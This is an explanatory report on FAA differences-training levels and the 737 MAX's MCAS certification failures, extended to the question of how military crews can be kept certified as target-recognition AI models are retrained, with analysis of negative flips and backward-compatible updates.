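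The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, forms a Flight Standardization Board from its staff for each new or modified aircraft. The board decides how much training pilots need. The FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), describes five levels of training. The examples below come from the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, a 2026 draft revision of the board's findings on the 737.

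| Level | How pilots learn | Example from the 737 | Check at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or revised manual pages | A passenger 737-800 converted to carry cargo | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | Warnings that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway | Oral or written exam |
| C | A device for practising one system or task | A new flight management computer in the 737-200 | Exercise on such a device |
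| D | A device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | New flat-panel displays in the 737-300 | Manoeuvres on such a device |
| E | A high-grade full flight simulator, or the aircraft itself | Take-off in a MAX with a false reading from a nose-angle sensor | Check in such a simulator or the aircraft |

The board sets the training and the check separately. A change marked D/C needs Level D training but only a Level C check.

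Level A is for changes that pilots will notice for themselves, or that won't affect safety if they forget the bulletin. Level B suits systems that work much like the old ones but need some explanation. From Level C upwards, pilots also have to practise. At Level E, the FAA may also create a separate type rating, and airlines would then lose much of the benefit of buying a variant of an aircraft they already fly.

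### How the board chooses a level

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, starts the process by picking the older aircraft for the comparison, listing the differences, and proposing a level for each one. It also proposes the tests and the criteria for passing them. The board can reject any of this or ask for more.

Some changes are so small that the board can decide on paper. Otherwise it uses up to three main tests, with pilots who are qualified on the old aircraft and have had no training on the new one:

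- **T1** checks whether the two aircraft are equivalent in practice. The pilots fly a check in the old aircraft and then another in the new one, without any training in between. If they do well enough, the level is A or B.
- **T2** compares how the aircraft handle. Pilots fly the same manoeuvres in both, again without training. If they fail, the new aircraft goes to Level E and gets its own type rating.
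- **T3** tries out the maker's proposed course. The pilots take it, pass a check, and then fly realistic routes with ordinary weather and air traffic control. If they struggle because the course is poor, the maker can revise it and try again with different pilots.

The results go into a table of differences, with a row for each change. The highest level in any row becomes the minimum for the whole move from one aircraft to the other. The board publishes a draft for comment and then issues a report, which FAA inspectors use to approve each airline's course.

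The level of training depends on what a change requires of the pilot. For example, airlines moving from the 737 Classic, a family of older models, to its successor, the Next Generation (NG), could order the same aircraft with displays laid out much like the Classic's or with a newer layout. With the Classic-style layout, the move is C/B, and an interactive computer course is enough. With the newer layout, it is D/C, and pilots need at least 12 hours of interactive computer lessons and 6 hours in a training device that simulates flight, followed by supervised flights on normal routes. The newer layout shows things like an arrow predicting the aircraft's speed, which pilots have to read while flying.

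Applying the method still takes judgement. In the 2026 draft, the FAA marks the NG's mechanical spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift) as a change in flight characteristics for pilots coming from the MAX, but it doesn't mark the MAX's electronically controlled spoilers as one for pilots coming from the NG. The difference may be justified, since a pilot is perhaps more likely to notice losing a helpful system than gaining one, but the table doesn't explain it.

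### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the NG, which made the aircraft less stable in some critical situations. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS was meant for unusual conditions, with the pilot flying by hand, the flaps up and the aircraft close to a stall. Boeing redesigned it during development and allowed it to move the stabiliser further.

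The most detailed account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The dates, software versions and training requirements below don't depend on the committee's view of anyone's motives, but its findings about concealment rest on its reading of Boeing's documents.

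The committee found that the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could trigger MCAS. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, so a crew that corrected the first push might face another. Boeing had rejected the idea of a light to show that MCAS was operating. A separate alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work as intended on the MAX.

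### How the MAX got Level B

Boeing made Level B training a design objective for the MAX, according to the House committee. The reason was commercial, since simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off the schedule. According to AVweb's *FAA To Require Sim Training on 737 MAX*, Boeing had insisted that NG pilots could fly the MAX without these sessions. An airline with a fleet of NGs could then add the new aircraft with little disruption.

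This goal wasn't improper in itself. FAA guidance encourages manufacturers to design related aircraft with common characteristics, and pilots who switch between the NG and the MAX are less likely to make mistakes if the two work alike. But the goal also gave Boeing a reason to treat a new system as unimportant. The committee describes a plan at the company to downplay MCAS, as well as pressure on airlines over training.

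The board ran T2 and T3 tests on Boeing's course for NG pilots in July and August 2016, using the FAA's then-current *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2013), and found the course suitable. Given the differences table, this isn't surprising. Even the 2026 draft lists about 75 design differences between the 737-800, an NG model, and the 737-8, the first MAX. The FAA rates every one of them at level A or B. Most are changes such as a relocated switch, a new warning light or a longer nose wheel leg.

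The FAA now lists MCAS in one of those rows, marks it as changing neither the flight characteristics nor the pilots' procedures, and assigns it Level B. That is reasonable when MCAS works correctly, because a pilot flying normally may never notice it. The danger was a false activation, which a T3 test can reveal only if the scenario includes one. The FAA's summary of the 2016 tests doesn't mention such a scenario. Without one, pilots who flew the rest of the aircraft well would have passed, and the tests would not have shown whether they could cope when MCAS acted on a faulty sensor.

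The board may not have known enough to ask. According to the committee, Boeing withheld crucial information "from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots". References to MCAS were removed from the pilots' material, so even a pilot who read the manual carefully wouldn't have learned how the system worked. The FAA revised its report on the 737 on 17 October 2018, twelve days before the first MAX crash, and that version still had no training requirement for MCAS.

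### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew tried to counter it, but their training had not covered MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa in clear weather on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people aboard. The House committee describes the circumstances as strikingly similar to those of the earlier Lion Air crash, with the pilots struggling to raise the nose.

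By the time the second crew flew, the FAA had issued an emergency directive about the Lion Air crash and Boeing had sent a message to the airlines that operated the MAX. But these warnings were written notices, which count as Level A training, the level the FAA reserves for changes that do no harm if a pilot forgets them. A pilot could read that the stabiliser might move by itself and memorise the correct response without having felt it happen.

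The correct response also has steps that are easy to do in the wrong order, so it is the kind of skill pilots should practise in a simulator. Pilots can stop the stabiliser's electric motor with cutout switches, but the FAA now wants them to first try using the motor to relieve the load on the control column. If they cut the power too early, they have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser back, which air loads at high speed can make very hard.

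### Faults in the simulators

Simulator training in 2018 might not have taught this skill well, because the MAX simulators had faults too. The House committee describes discrepancy reports, which record where a simulator doesn't match the aircraft, as well as pressure to keep to the schedule. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA listed simulator upgrades. Operators had to install newer software and check that the manual trim wheel took the right force to turn and moved the right distance.

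If a simulator's wheel turns too easily, a crew that practises cutting off the motor and winding the stabiliser back by hand will succeed every time. The crew will then expect the same in the aircraft, where the wheel may barely move. Such a session could be negative training, like the American Airlines rudder exercise.

### How much did pilot skill matter?

The argument for blaming the crews is that they didn't need to know about MCAS. Pilots already had a checklist for a stabiliser that moves without a command, a known emergency on the 737 called a runaway stabiliser. On this view, the checklist would stop the movement whatever its cause, and a well-trained crew should have recognised the problem and used the cutout switches in time.

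The regulators' next steps give this some support. When the FAA added training for the MAX, it also added simulator training for pilots of the NG, which has no MCAS but has similar warning and trim systems. It wouldn't have done so if it thought 737 pilots were already good enough at handling these emergencies. The 2026 draft goes further and tells airlines to list manoeuvres for pilots to fly by hand.

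The counterargument is that a false MCAS activation didn't look like the emergency in the checklist. One faulty sensor could set off several alerts at once, including false airspeed warnings, and the crew had to work out which problem to deal with first. The 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had similar trouble diagnosing faulty instruments, and a MAX crew close to the ground had much less time.

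The House committee found that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would respond quickly. The most telling evidence seems to be a scenario the committee describes, tested by a Boeing pilot, in which a delay of about ten seconds proved "catastrophic". If a test pilot could take that long, the design left too little margin for an airline crew that was not expecting the failure.

The FAA certifies airliners for use by ordinary pilots around the world, and two crews from different airlines failed to control the same fault within five months. This suggests that the main problems were the aircraft and the training. Better pilots might still have saved one or both aircraft, and two accidents are too few to rule out weaknesses in the crews.

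The board's tests may also have overstated how well pilots would cope. Before the MAX was grounded, the airline pilots in them typically came from US carriers and didn't necessarily represent a range of skill, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Both crashes involved foreign airlines. A more varied group of pilots would have made the 2016 tests fairer, but could have exposed the danger only if a pilot had faced a false activation.

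### Design, disclosure and training

The faults fall under three headings, each of which led to a different remedy.

| Fault | What went wrong | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One bad sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly | New flight-control software, with a monitor that compares the two computers' trim commands |
| Disclosure | Boeing withheld information from the FAA, airlines and pilots | Makers must disclose systems that can act without a pilot's command |
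| Training | Pilots never practised the failure | Simulator session before a pilot's first MAX flight, and repeated practice |

The design fault was the most serious. If the MAX's software had ignored a single bad sensor, neither crash would have happened, whatever the pilots had learned from their Level B course.

Pilot training depended on what Boeing disclosed. An instructor can't teach a failure that the manufacturer hasn't described, and the board can't set the right level of training for it. If Boeing had fully explained the failure, the FAA might have required a simulator session or, better still, a change to the software.

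The training fault was partly a consequence of the other two, and Boeing was not solely responsible for it. The committee also accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight", and the agency had the power to question Boeing more closely. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

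### From a classroom lesson to a simulator

The FAA didn't immediately conclude that MAX pilots needed simulator training. In March 2019, the month of the Ethiopian crash, the board evaluated revised flight-control software. It used a T2 test to compare the MAX's handling with the NG's and a T1 test to compare two versions of the software, which it found equivalent for both handling and pilot training. The draft report that followed added MCAS to the required classroom topics but, according to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*, didn't require simulator training.

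In September 2020 the board evaluated another software version, the revised emergency checklists and all the proposed training. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020), issued on 16 November, required every pilot to complete special ground and flight training before flying the MAX. According to AIN (2020), the draft report called for each pilot to see MCAS activate in a full flight simulator as the aircraft approached or entered a stall during manual flight.

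The training requirement had gone up between the two drafts, even though the aircraft had become safer. The most likely explanation is that the 2019 evaluation covered whether the new software made the aircraft fly differently, while the 2020 evaluation also covered what pilots would have to do if something failed. Pilots could need simulator training for those failures even if the software did not change how the aircraft flew.

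The current table puts three exercises at Level E for training: a demonstration of MCAS, a take-off with a false high angle-of-attack reading, and a failure involving the new trim monitor. Pilots must do these exercises but don't have to pass a separate check on them at the time, because the FAA puts all three at Level A for checking. Level E allows the FAA to create a new type rating but doesn't require it to, and the MAX stayed under the B-737 rating.

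Pilots must keep practising runaway stabiliser, manual trim and unreliable airspeed, at least once every 36 months. They must also keep practising cases where one fault sets off several alerts. Because people quickly lose skills they don't use, three years is a long gap for a skill that pilots may need within seconds, though airlines can schedule these exercises more often.

### The 2020 certification law

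Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions deal with the information and assumptions behind pilot training.

The maker of a transport aircraft has to disclose safety-critical information about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. The FAA's guidance includes software that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably, a description that closely fits MCAS. The maker should explain what the system is for, how it can fail and how the crew will know it is operating.

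For larger airliners, the maker should also justify its assumptions about how pilots will respond to serious failures and how long they have before the effects get worse. This addresses the weakness the House committee found in Boeing's work. The maker doesn't have to time a representative group of pilots in every case, so the quality of the justification still depends on how hard the FAA questions it.

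The law also requires the board to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers, in its evaluations, as Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports. These pilots fly the tests but don't join the board. The FAA adopted this policy in December 2021 but didn't publish its full revised guidance until September 2025.

The board applied the new rule when it evaluated the 737-10, the longest MAX, in May and June 2026. It tested eight pilots, two from the FAA and a captain and a co-pilot from each of the United States, Canada and Ireland. Their experience ranged from 2,600 to 35,000, presumably in flight hours. This was a wider mix than before, but even the least experienced pilot had flown a good deal. An airline that hires co-pilots with a few hundred hours might get different results from the same course.

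### Who supplies the facts

The maker still starts the process. It lists the differences, proposes the level, designs the course and suggests how to interpret the test results. The maker does this because nobody outside the company knows a new aircraft as well. A regulator that tried to discover every difference would need to repeat much of the design work.

It also means that the company with the most to gain from a short course initially decides what to tell the regulator. The incentive can influence those decisions without anyone lying. An engineer can describe a new function as a small addition to an old one, and a manager can leave it out of a manual because pilots will rarely encounter it. Each choice may seem defensible, but they all shorten the course, and the board sees only the result.

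Because the board is independent, it can choose its own pilots, reject the manufacturer's proposals and demand a retest. Pilots' unions and airlines can also object to the draft. These checks protect against a poor training course much better than against missing information, because no one can object to a failure they haven't heard of. The disclosure rules are therefore probably a more important reform than the simulator session, which covers a failure that everyone now knows about.

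They don't remove the incentive. A new variant that needs little training is still easier to sell, and the FAA still relies on the maker for equipment as well as information. In 2026 it assessed a new angle-of-attack system for the MAX, again to decide what to teach pilots. The board tried the system in Boeing's fixed-base simulator and found that Level A training, a written explanation, was enough. That may well be right, because this time the board knew about the system and examined the training directly. It didn't assess the move back from an aircraft with the new system to one without it, and the draft refers pilots of the older aircraft to the special MAX training instead.

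## Can crew certification keep pace with changing software versions?

When an airliner changes, the FAA compares the new version with the old one before any airline's pilots fly it, and the process can take months. The US Navy can now retrain a target-recognition model in about a week. Certification can keep up with releases that fast only if most of them require very little new crew training, and someone has to measure each release to find out whether it does.

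### How often fielded models change

The best-documented case is Project AMMO, in which the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, speed up the retraining of models that help uncrewed underwater vehicles recognise mines and other targets. According to the DIU director, operators previously pulled the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*).

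The Navy tried the new tools at an exercise in the autumn of 2023 and cut update time by 97 per cent, to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, gives different starting points, claiming that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports that in 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino to help its drones learn to recognise new mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

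These figures show how quickly the Navy can produce an update, not how often crews receive one. No public record appears to list the release dates of any fielded US targeting model. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue page for another supplier's tools, gives enemy activity and changing missions as reasons for rapid retraining. If those are the reasons for updates, releases probably come in bursts, with several in a month when an enemy changes its equipment and then none for a while. A fixed yearly training calendar would fit that pattern badly.

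### Rules that favour frequent releases

Pentagon policy encourages this speed. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a policy of the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It covers nearly all the department's software, including software embedded in equipment. Developers must treat software as "an evolving system that is never done", deploy working versions frequently, and test continuously rather than only at the end.

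Crew certification is still a discrete checkpoint. The instruction directs the services to adapt acquisition, cybersecurity and testing to continuous delivery, but not crew training. Its AI training requirement covers development teams, who must learn about topics such as faults in AI-generated code.

Some of its other provisions could help crews. The services must check an AI system's performance against benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. Software must also allow rollback, so a unit could return to the version its crews know. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights another provision, which requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer can read altered code line by line but would learn very little from reading the altered numbers inside a retrained model.

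The counter-drone memo of September 2026 adds pressure on the people who approve weapons. It requires them to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). ExecutiveGov reports that they must also reuse other services' test results and issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A corrected copy dated 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

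Neither outlet reports how the memo defines the "material change" that would justify a repeat safety review. A service that looked only at average accuracy could reasonably decide that a retrained model with fewer errors creates no new risk, but it would overlook what the crew has learned about the old model.

### Why a better model can mislead a trained crew

Suppose testers run two versions of a model on the same 10,000 labelled images. Version 1 gets 500 wrong and version 2 gets 300 wrong, but version 1 got 150 of those 300 right.

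| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Version 1 wrong | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The 150 images in the top row are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them as a share of all cases, called the negative flip rate, which here is 1.5 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides that rate by the new version's error rate, which gives the share of its errors that the old version did not make. Here that share is 50 per cent. This figure matters more to the crew, because half of version 2's mistakes are on cases where they had learned to trust the system.

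Suppose the crew catches 80 per cent of familiar kinds of error and 20 per cent of new kinds. Both rates are invented, but the Berlin experiments found that people guard mainly against failures they have already encountered.

| Situation | Errors the model makes | Errors that get past the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, trained crew | 500 | 100 |
| Version 2, same crew, no new training | 150 familiar and 150 new | 30 + 120 = 150 |
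| Version 2, crew trained on the new errors | 300 | 60 |

Version 2 makes 40 per cent fewer errors than version 1, but 50 per cent more get past the crew until the crew is retrained. A less skilled crew, which caught only half of the familiar errors, would benefit from the update immediately, letting 195 errors through instead of 250. With these numbers, the update does harm only if the crew used to catch more than about 66 per cent of version 1's errors. An unexplained update is therefore most harmful for the best-trained crews.

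Crews may not be able to spot a flip from the confidence score. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases even images with high confidence can flip. It adds that flips are most likely when developers add new classes of object. According to Verdict, a Navy officer told the DIU that the new models in Project AMMO "were trained against an expanded threat environment". If that meant adding new kinds of target, it is the sort of update that most needs checking for flips on the old ones.

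An ordinary comparison of two versions can also miss that the new one is easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly, but an attacker can now fool it with a small alteration. A weapon's new version might recognise an unaltered tank as well as the old one did but be easier to deceive with paint. Testers would find this only if they repeated the deception tests on each release.

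### Experiments with updated models

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect on people. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers saw some of each object's features, such as colour and shape, and could learn which combinations Marvin got wrong. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which earned nothing.

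Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worwho accepted everything would break even. A worker who knew exactly when to distrust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some workers, the new version made no new kinds of error. For example, if the old version failed on blue squares, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. For other workers, the new version was more accurate overall but failed on some objects that the old one got right.

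Workers did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Their scores dropped at the update and later levelled off.

The workers learned from immediate feedback on every object. Drone crews may never find out whether a vehicle they struck was a launcher, so they would probably take much longer to notice that a model had changed. But crews have officers and instructors who can tell them about the update, and they have stronger reasons than the workers did to pay attention.

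Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

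Every new model was better overall, but the scores were only 40 to 76 per cent. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an extreme change, and a mature weapon model that gains a few thousand images should change less. In the 10,000-image example, the score is 98.4 per cent (9,350 out of 9,500). A commander who saw only that figure would be unlikely to guess that half of the remaining errors were new.

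More recent models also fail on some tasks that their earlier versions handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of language models with seven to nine billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. These models write text and code, so the rates don't carry over to a target detector.

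### The timing problem

If a developer releases a new version every 30 days and the force needs 45 days from each release to retrain all its crews, instructors working at a steady rate will have trained two-thirds of the crews when the next version arrives. At that moment no crew is trained on the version in use, and at no point in the cycle are all crews up to date.

If $T$ is the time between releases and $R$ is the time needed to retrain everyone, the share of days on which all crews are trained on the current version is

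$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{R}{T}\right)$$

Suppose a new software version is released every $T$ days, each release voids existing certifications, and recertifying all crews at a steady rate takes $R$ days. The average share of crews certified on the current version is then $1 - R/2T$ when $R$ is less than $T$, and $T/2R$ when $R$ is greater.

| Days between releases | Days to retrain all crews | Days per release with every crew up to date | Average share of crews up to date |
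|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 45 | 135 | 88% |
| 60 | 45 | 15 | 63% |
| 30 | 45 | 0 | 33% |
| 6 | 45 | 0 | 7% |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 95% |

The 180-day row roughly matches the Navy's old process for undersea models, when slow engineering gave instructors plenty of time. The 6-day row shows what would happen if crews received new models as fast as the new tools can produce them. Hiring more instructors helps, but a force would need fifteen times the training staff to get from 45 days to three. Shortening the course is more practical if the change in the model is small enough to teach quickly.

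### Measuring what changed

Boeing could have fully described MCAS, a flight-control function, in its list of differences between the 737 MAX and earlier 737s, because MCAS followed a rule that engineers had written. The developer of a retrained model may be unable to describe how the model's behaviour has changed, because nobody chose the new behaviour.

Testers can instead measure what changed by running both versions on the same images. They collect the negative flips, which are the images the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and sort them into kinds that a crew would recognise, such as lorries under netting or tanks seen from directly above. The crew doesn't need to know why the model changed, so for training, a good list of flips could serve about as well as a list of design changes.

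The list is only as good as the test images. If version 2 makes no new errors on 30 pictures of netted lorries, its true rate of new errors on such lorries could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 pictures. A force that cares about ten kinds of vehicle in four sets of conditions would need 12,000. Labelling them at a minute each would take only 200 hours, but finding 300 pictures of an enemy's launcher in snow may be impossible.

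The developer could compare the two versions most easily, since it has both and most of the data, but it has an interest in reporting a small change. It can also be unclear which company is responsible. In Project AMMO, five companies supply the tools while others, including Northrop Grumman and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, build the recognition models, according to ExecutiveBiz. The service's own testers are a better choice, because the Department of Defense already requires tests of later changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They would need a set of images that the developer never sees.

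As the FAA does with pilots, testers could give version 2 to ten crews certified on version 1, with no training on the new version, and count how many of its errors the crews miss. This would measure the risk directly, including errors that look minor on paper but that every crew misses. Negative flips make up only 1.5 per cent of the cases in the example, so testers would have to add extra ones to the exercise. With monthly releases, testing ten crews for one day per release would take about 120 crew-days a year.

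### Training scaled to the change

With those measurements, a service could set the amount of training by how much the model's behaviour has changed, as the FAA does with its levels for airline pilots. No published military scale of this kind appears to exist. One might look like this:

| What testers find | What crews do |
|---|---|
| Few new errors, in no recognisable pattern | Read a one-page release note |
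| New errors of one recognisable kind | Half an hour with recorded examples, then a short quiz |
| Several new kinds of error, or more missed targets | A day of differences training with seeded failures, then a check as a crew |
| A new class of target, sensor or firing mode | Full recertification |

For a unit of 60 operators, a full day of training after each of twelve releases a year would take 5,760 hours, roughly three and a half people's full-time work. If three releases need a day and the other nine need half an hour, the total falls to 1,710 hours. Instructors who can fit sixteen half-hour sessions into an eight-hour day would also train all the crews in about three days instead of 45.

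Release notes alone are the cheapest remedy and the weakest. A warning alone was not enough for the second MAX crew or for most of the Berlin students. A note that shows six pictures of new errors would presumably work better than a sentence about improved performance. It should also list what the update has fixed. If the model now identifies netted lorries more accurately, for example, a crew that keeps overruling it on them will often overrule correct answers. Such a note would be useful to an enemy, so it would have to be secret, and crews at remote posts might get it late.

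### Holding a version fixed

A force can also freeze the software for the length of a deployment. The crew certifies on one version and switches to a newer one only after returning home. This requires no extra training during the deployment, but the crew goes without the improvements in newer versions.

If version 2 becomes available on day 30 of a 180-day deployment, a crew that judges 20 outputs a day has 3,000 left to judge. At the earlier catch rates, the crew would miss 30 errors if it stayed with version 1, 45 if it installed version 2 without training, and 18 if it trained on version 2 first. Freezing the software is therefore better than a silent update but worse than stopping for a day to learn the new version.

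A compromise is to install each new version only on the systems of crews that have trained on it. Every crew then works with software it knows, although the force has to support two or more versions at once. If each release required 45 days of training and a new one came out every 30 days, the force would also have to skip one release in three. This approach suits drones and missile batteries better than shared software like Maven, where it may be hard to give two analysts different versions of the same model.

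A model's accuracy can change even when its software is frozen. If the enemy starts using a new kind of camouflage, version 1 will make errors the crew has never seen.

### Training the model to keep its old correct answers

Developers can reduce negative flips when they retrain. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

$L$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. $D$, which they call dissonance, is an extra penalty that applies only to examples the old model got right. The developer chooses $\lambda_c$, and a larger value puts more weight on preserving the old model's correct answers. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. They also tried making the new model imitate the old one, but this also copies the old model's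 mistakes.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that simply retraining on old and new data together produces many flips, and proposes instead blending the numbers inside the old and new models. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) deals with flips that appear as developers add newly labelled examples. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the update to each user's experience. This tailoring improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of about 13 per cent in one set of tests, but the gain varied widely between users. For a weapon, it would mean a separate version for each crew, and testers would have to check all of them.

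This remedy is attractive because it takes no time from crews, but the developer must keep the old model and may have to accept slightly lower accuracy. A service could write a limit on negative flips for each kind of target into the contract. But even the more compatible updates in Bansal and colleagues' tests made some new errors, so somebody would have to measure those errors and teach crews about them.

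### Running both versions for a while

By definition, the two versions disagree on every negative flip. If the system ran both and marked each disagreement, the crew in the 10,000-image example would see between 500 and 650 marks, including all 150 new errors. The crew would have to recheck only about one output in 17. Some marks would show vehicles that the old version found and the new one misses. Marking these is valuable because people are especially bad at noticing what a machine doesn't flag.

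Most of the marks would be false alarms, since version 2 is right in 350 of those cases. Marking only the likely flips would be better. Sheng and Lu tested ways of predicting them, including the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions' outputs differed. The best measure depended on the task, and combining measures rarely improved on the best single one. Sheng and Lu also tried sending high-risk cases back to the old model, but present this only as a proof of concept.

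Running two models at once for a month after each release takes more computing power. A server that processes satellite images could probably handle this, but a small drone with a $70 guidance module probably couldn't.

### Certifying crews to a performance envelope

A certificate could cover any version whose behaviour stays within set limits, instead of naming one version. For example, the model might have to miss no more than one launcher in ten and mislabel no more than one civilian lorry in fifty, in each of the conditions the crew trained for. Crews would retrain only when a release fell outside these limits.

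The envelope has to include a limit on new errors for each kind of target, because a limit on overall accuracy wouldn't be enough. Both versions in the 10,000-image example would pass a limit of 5 per cent errors, and the second would still mislead the crew. Testers would therefore need the same large set of images as before. Crews would also need broader initial training, perhaps with three or four versions of the model in the simulator, so that they learn to look for errors and don't just memorise one version's weak spots. This seems promising, and it resembles Hawley's advice to train Patriot crews on varied cases, but nobody appears to have tested whether crews trained this way cope better with an update. Until someone does, a service would be relying on a certificate that covers software its crews have never used.

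### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for a plan of future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change in a machine-learning model and how it will test each change. Once the plan is approved, updates within it don't need a new application.

A similar plan for a weapon could define "material change" before an update is urgent. It might allow retraining on new pictures of the same targets, and set the number of new errors that triggers a safety review and a lower number that triggers crew training. The directive's rule on substantially different algorithms leaves room for this because it depends on whether a modified weapon falls outside the earlier approval, and officials could write the limits into that approval.

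Writing the plan takes engineers, testers and instructors months, but they do it once per weapon rather than for every release. Unlike a medical device, a weapon also faces an enemy. If the enemy introduces a decoy that nobody foresaw, the necessary fix may fall outside the plan, and the force must again decide under pressure.

### When waiting costs more than updating

All these remedies except running both versions delay an update or make it more expensive, and delay can also kill people. Suppose an enemy lays a new kind of mine, and the current model finds 30 per cent of them while a retrained model finds 90 per cent. Over the next 45 days, the drones will pass over 20 of the new mines and 80 of a familiar type. The retrained model misses eight of the familiar mines, while the current model misses four.

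| | New mines missed | Familiar mines missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version until every crew has trained | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Install the retrained version at once | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The commander should install the new version at once, even though crews will wrongly trust it on some familiar mines. In the 10,000-image example, the same commander should wait for the training, because an untrained crew would let through more errors than before. Accuracy figures for the two models aren't enough to decide this, so the commander should also compare the errors that get past the crew with the old version in today's conditions with those that would get past the same crew with the new one.

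A service can install an urgent update without abandoning certification. It could give the crew a same-day note with pictures of the familiar mines that the new version misses, and a provisional certificate that lapses unless the crew completes differences training within, say, two weeks. The counter-drone memo already provides for time-limited approvals of equipment, and a service could apply the same idea to operators.
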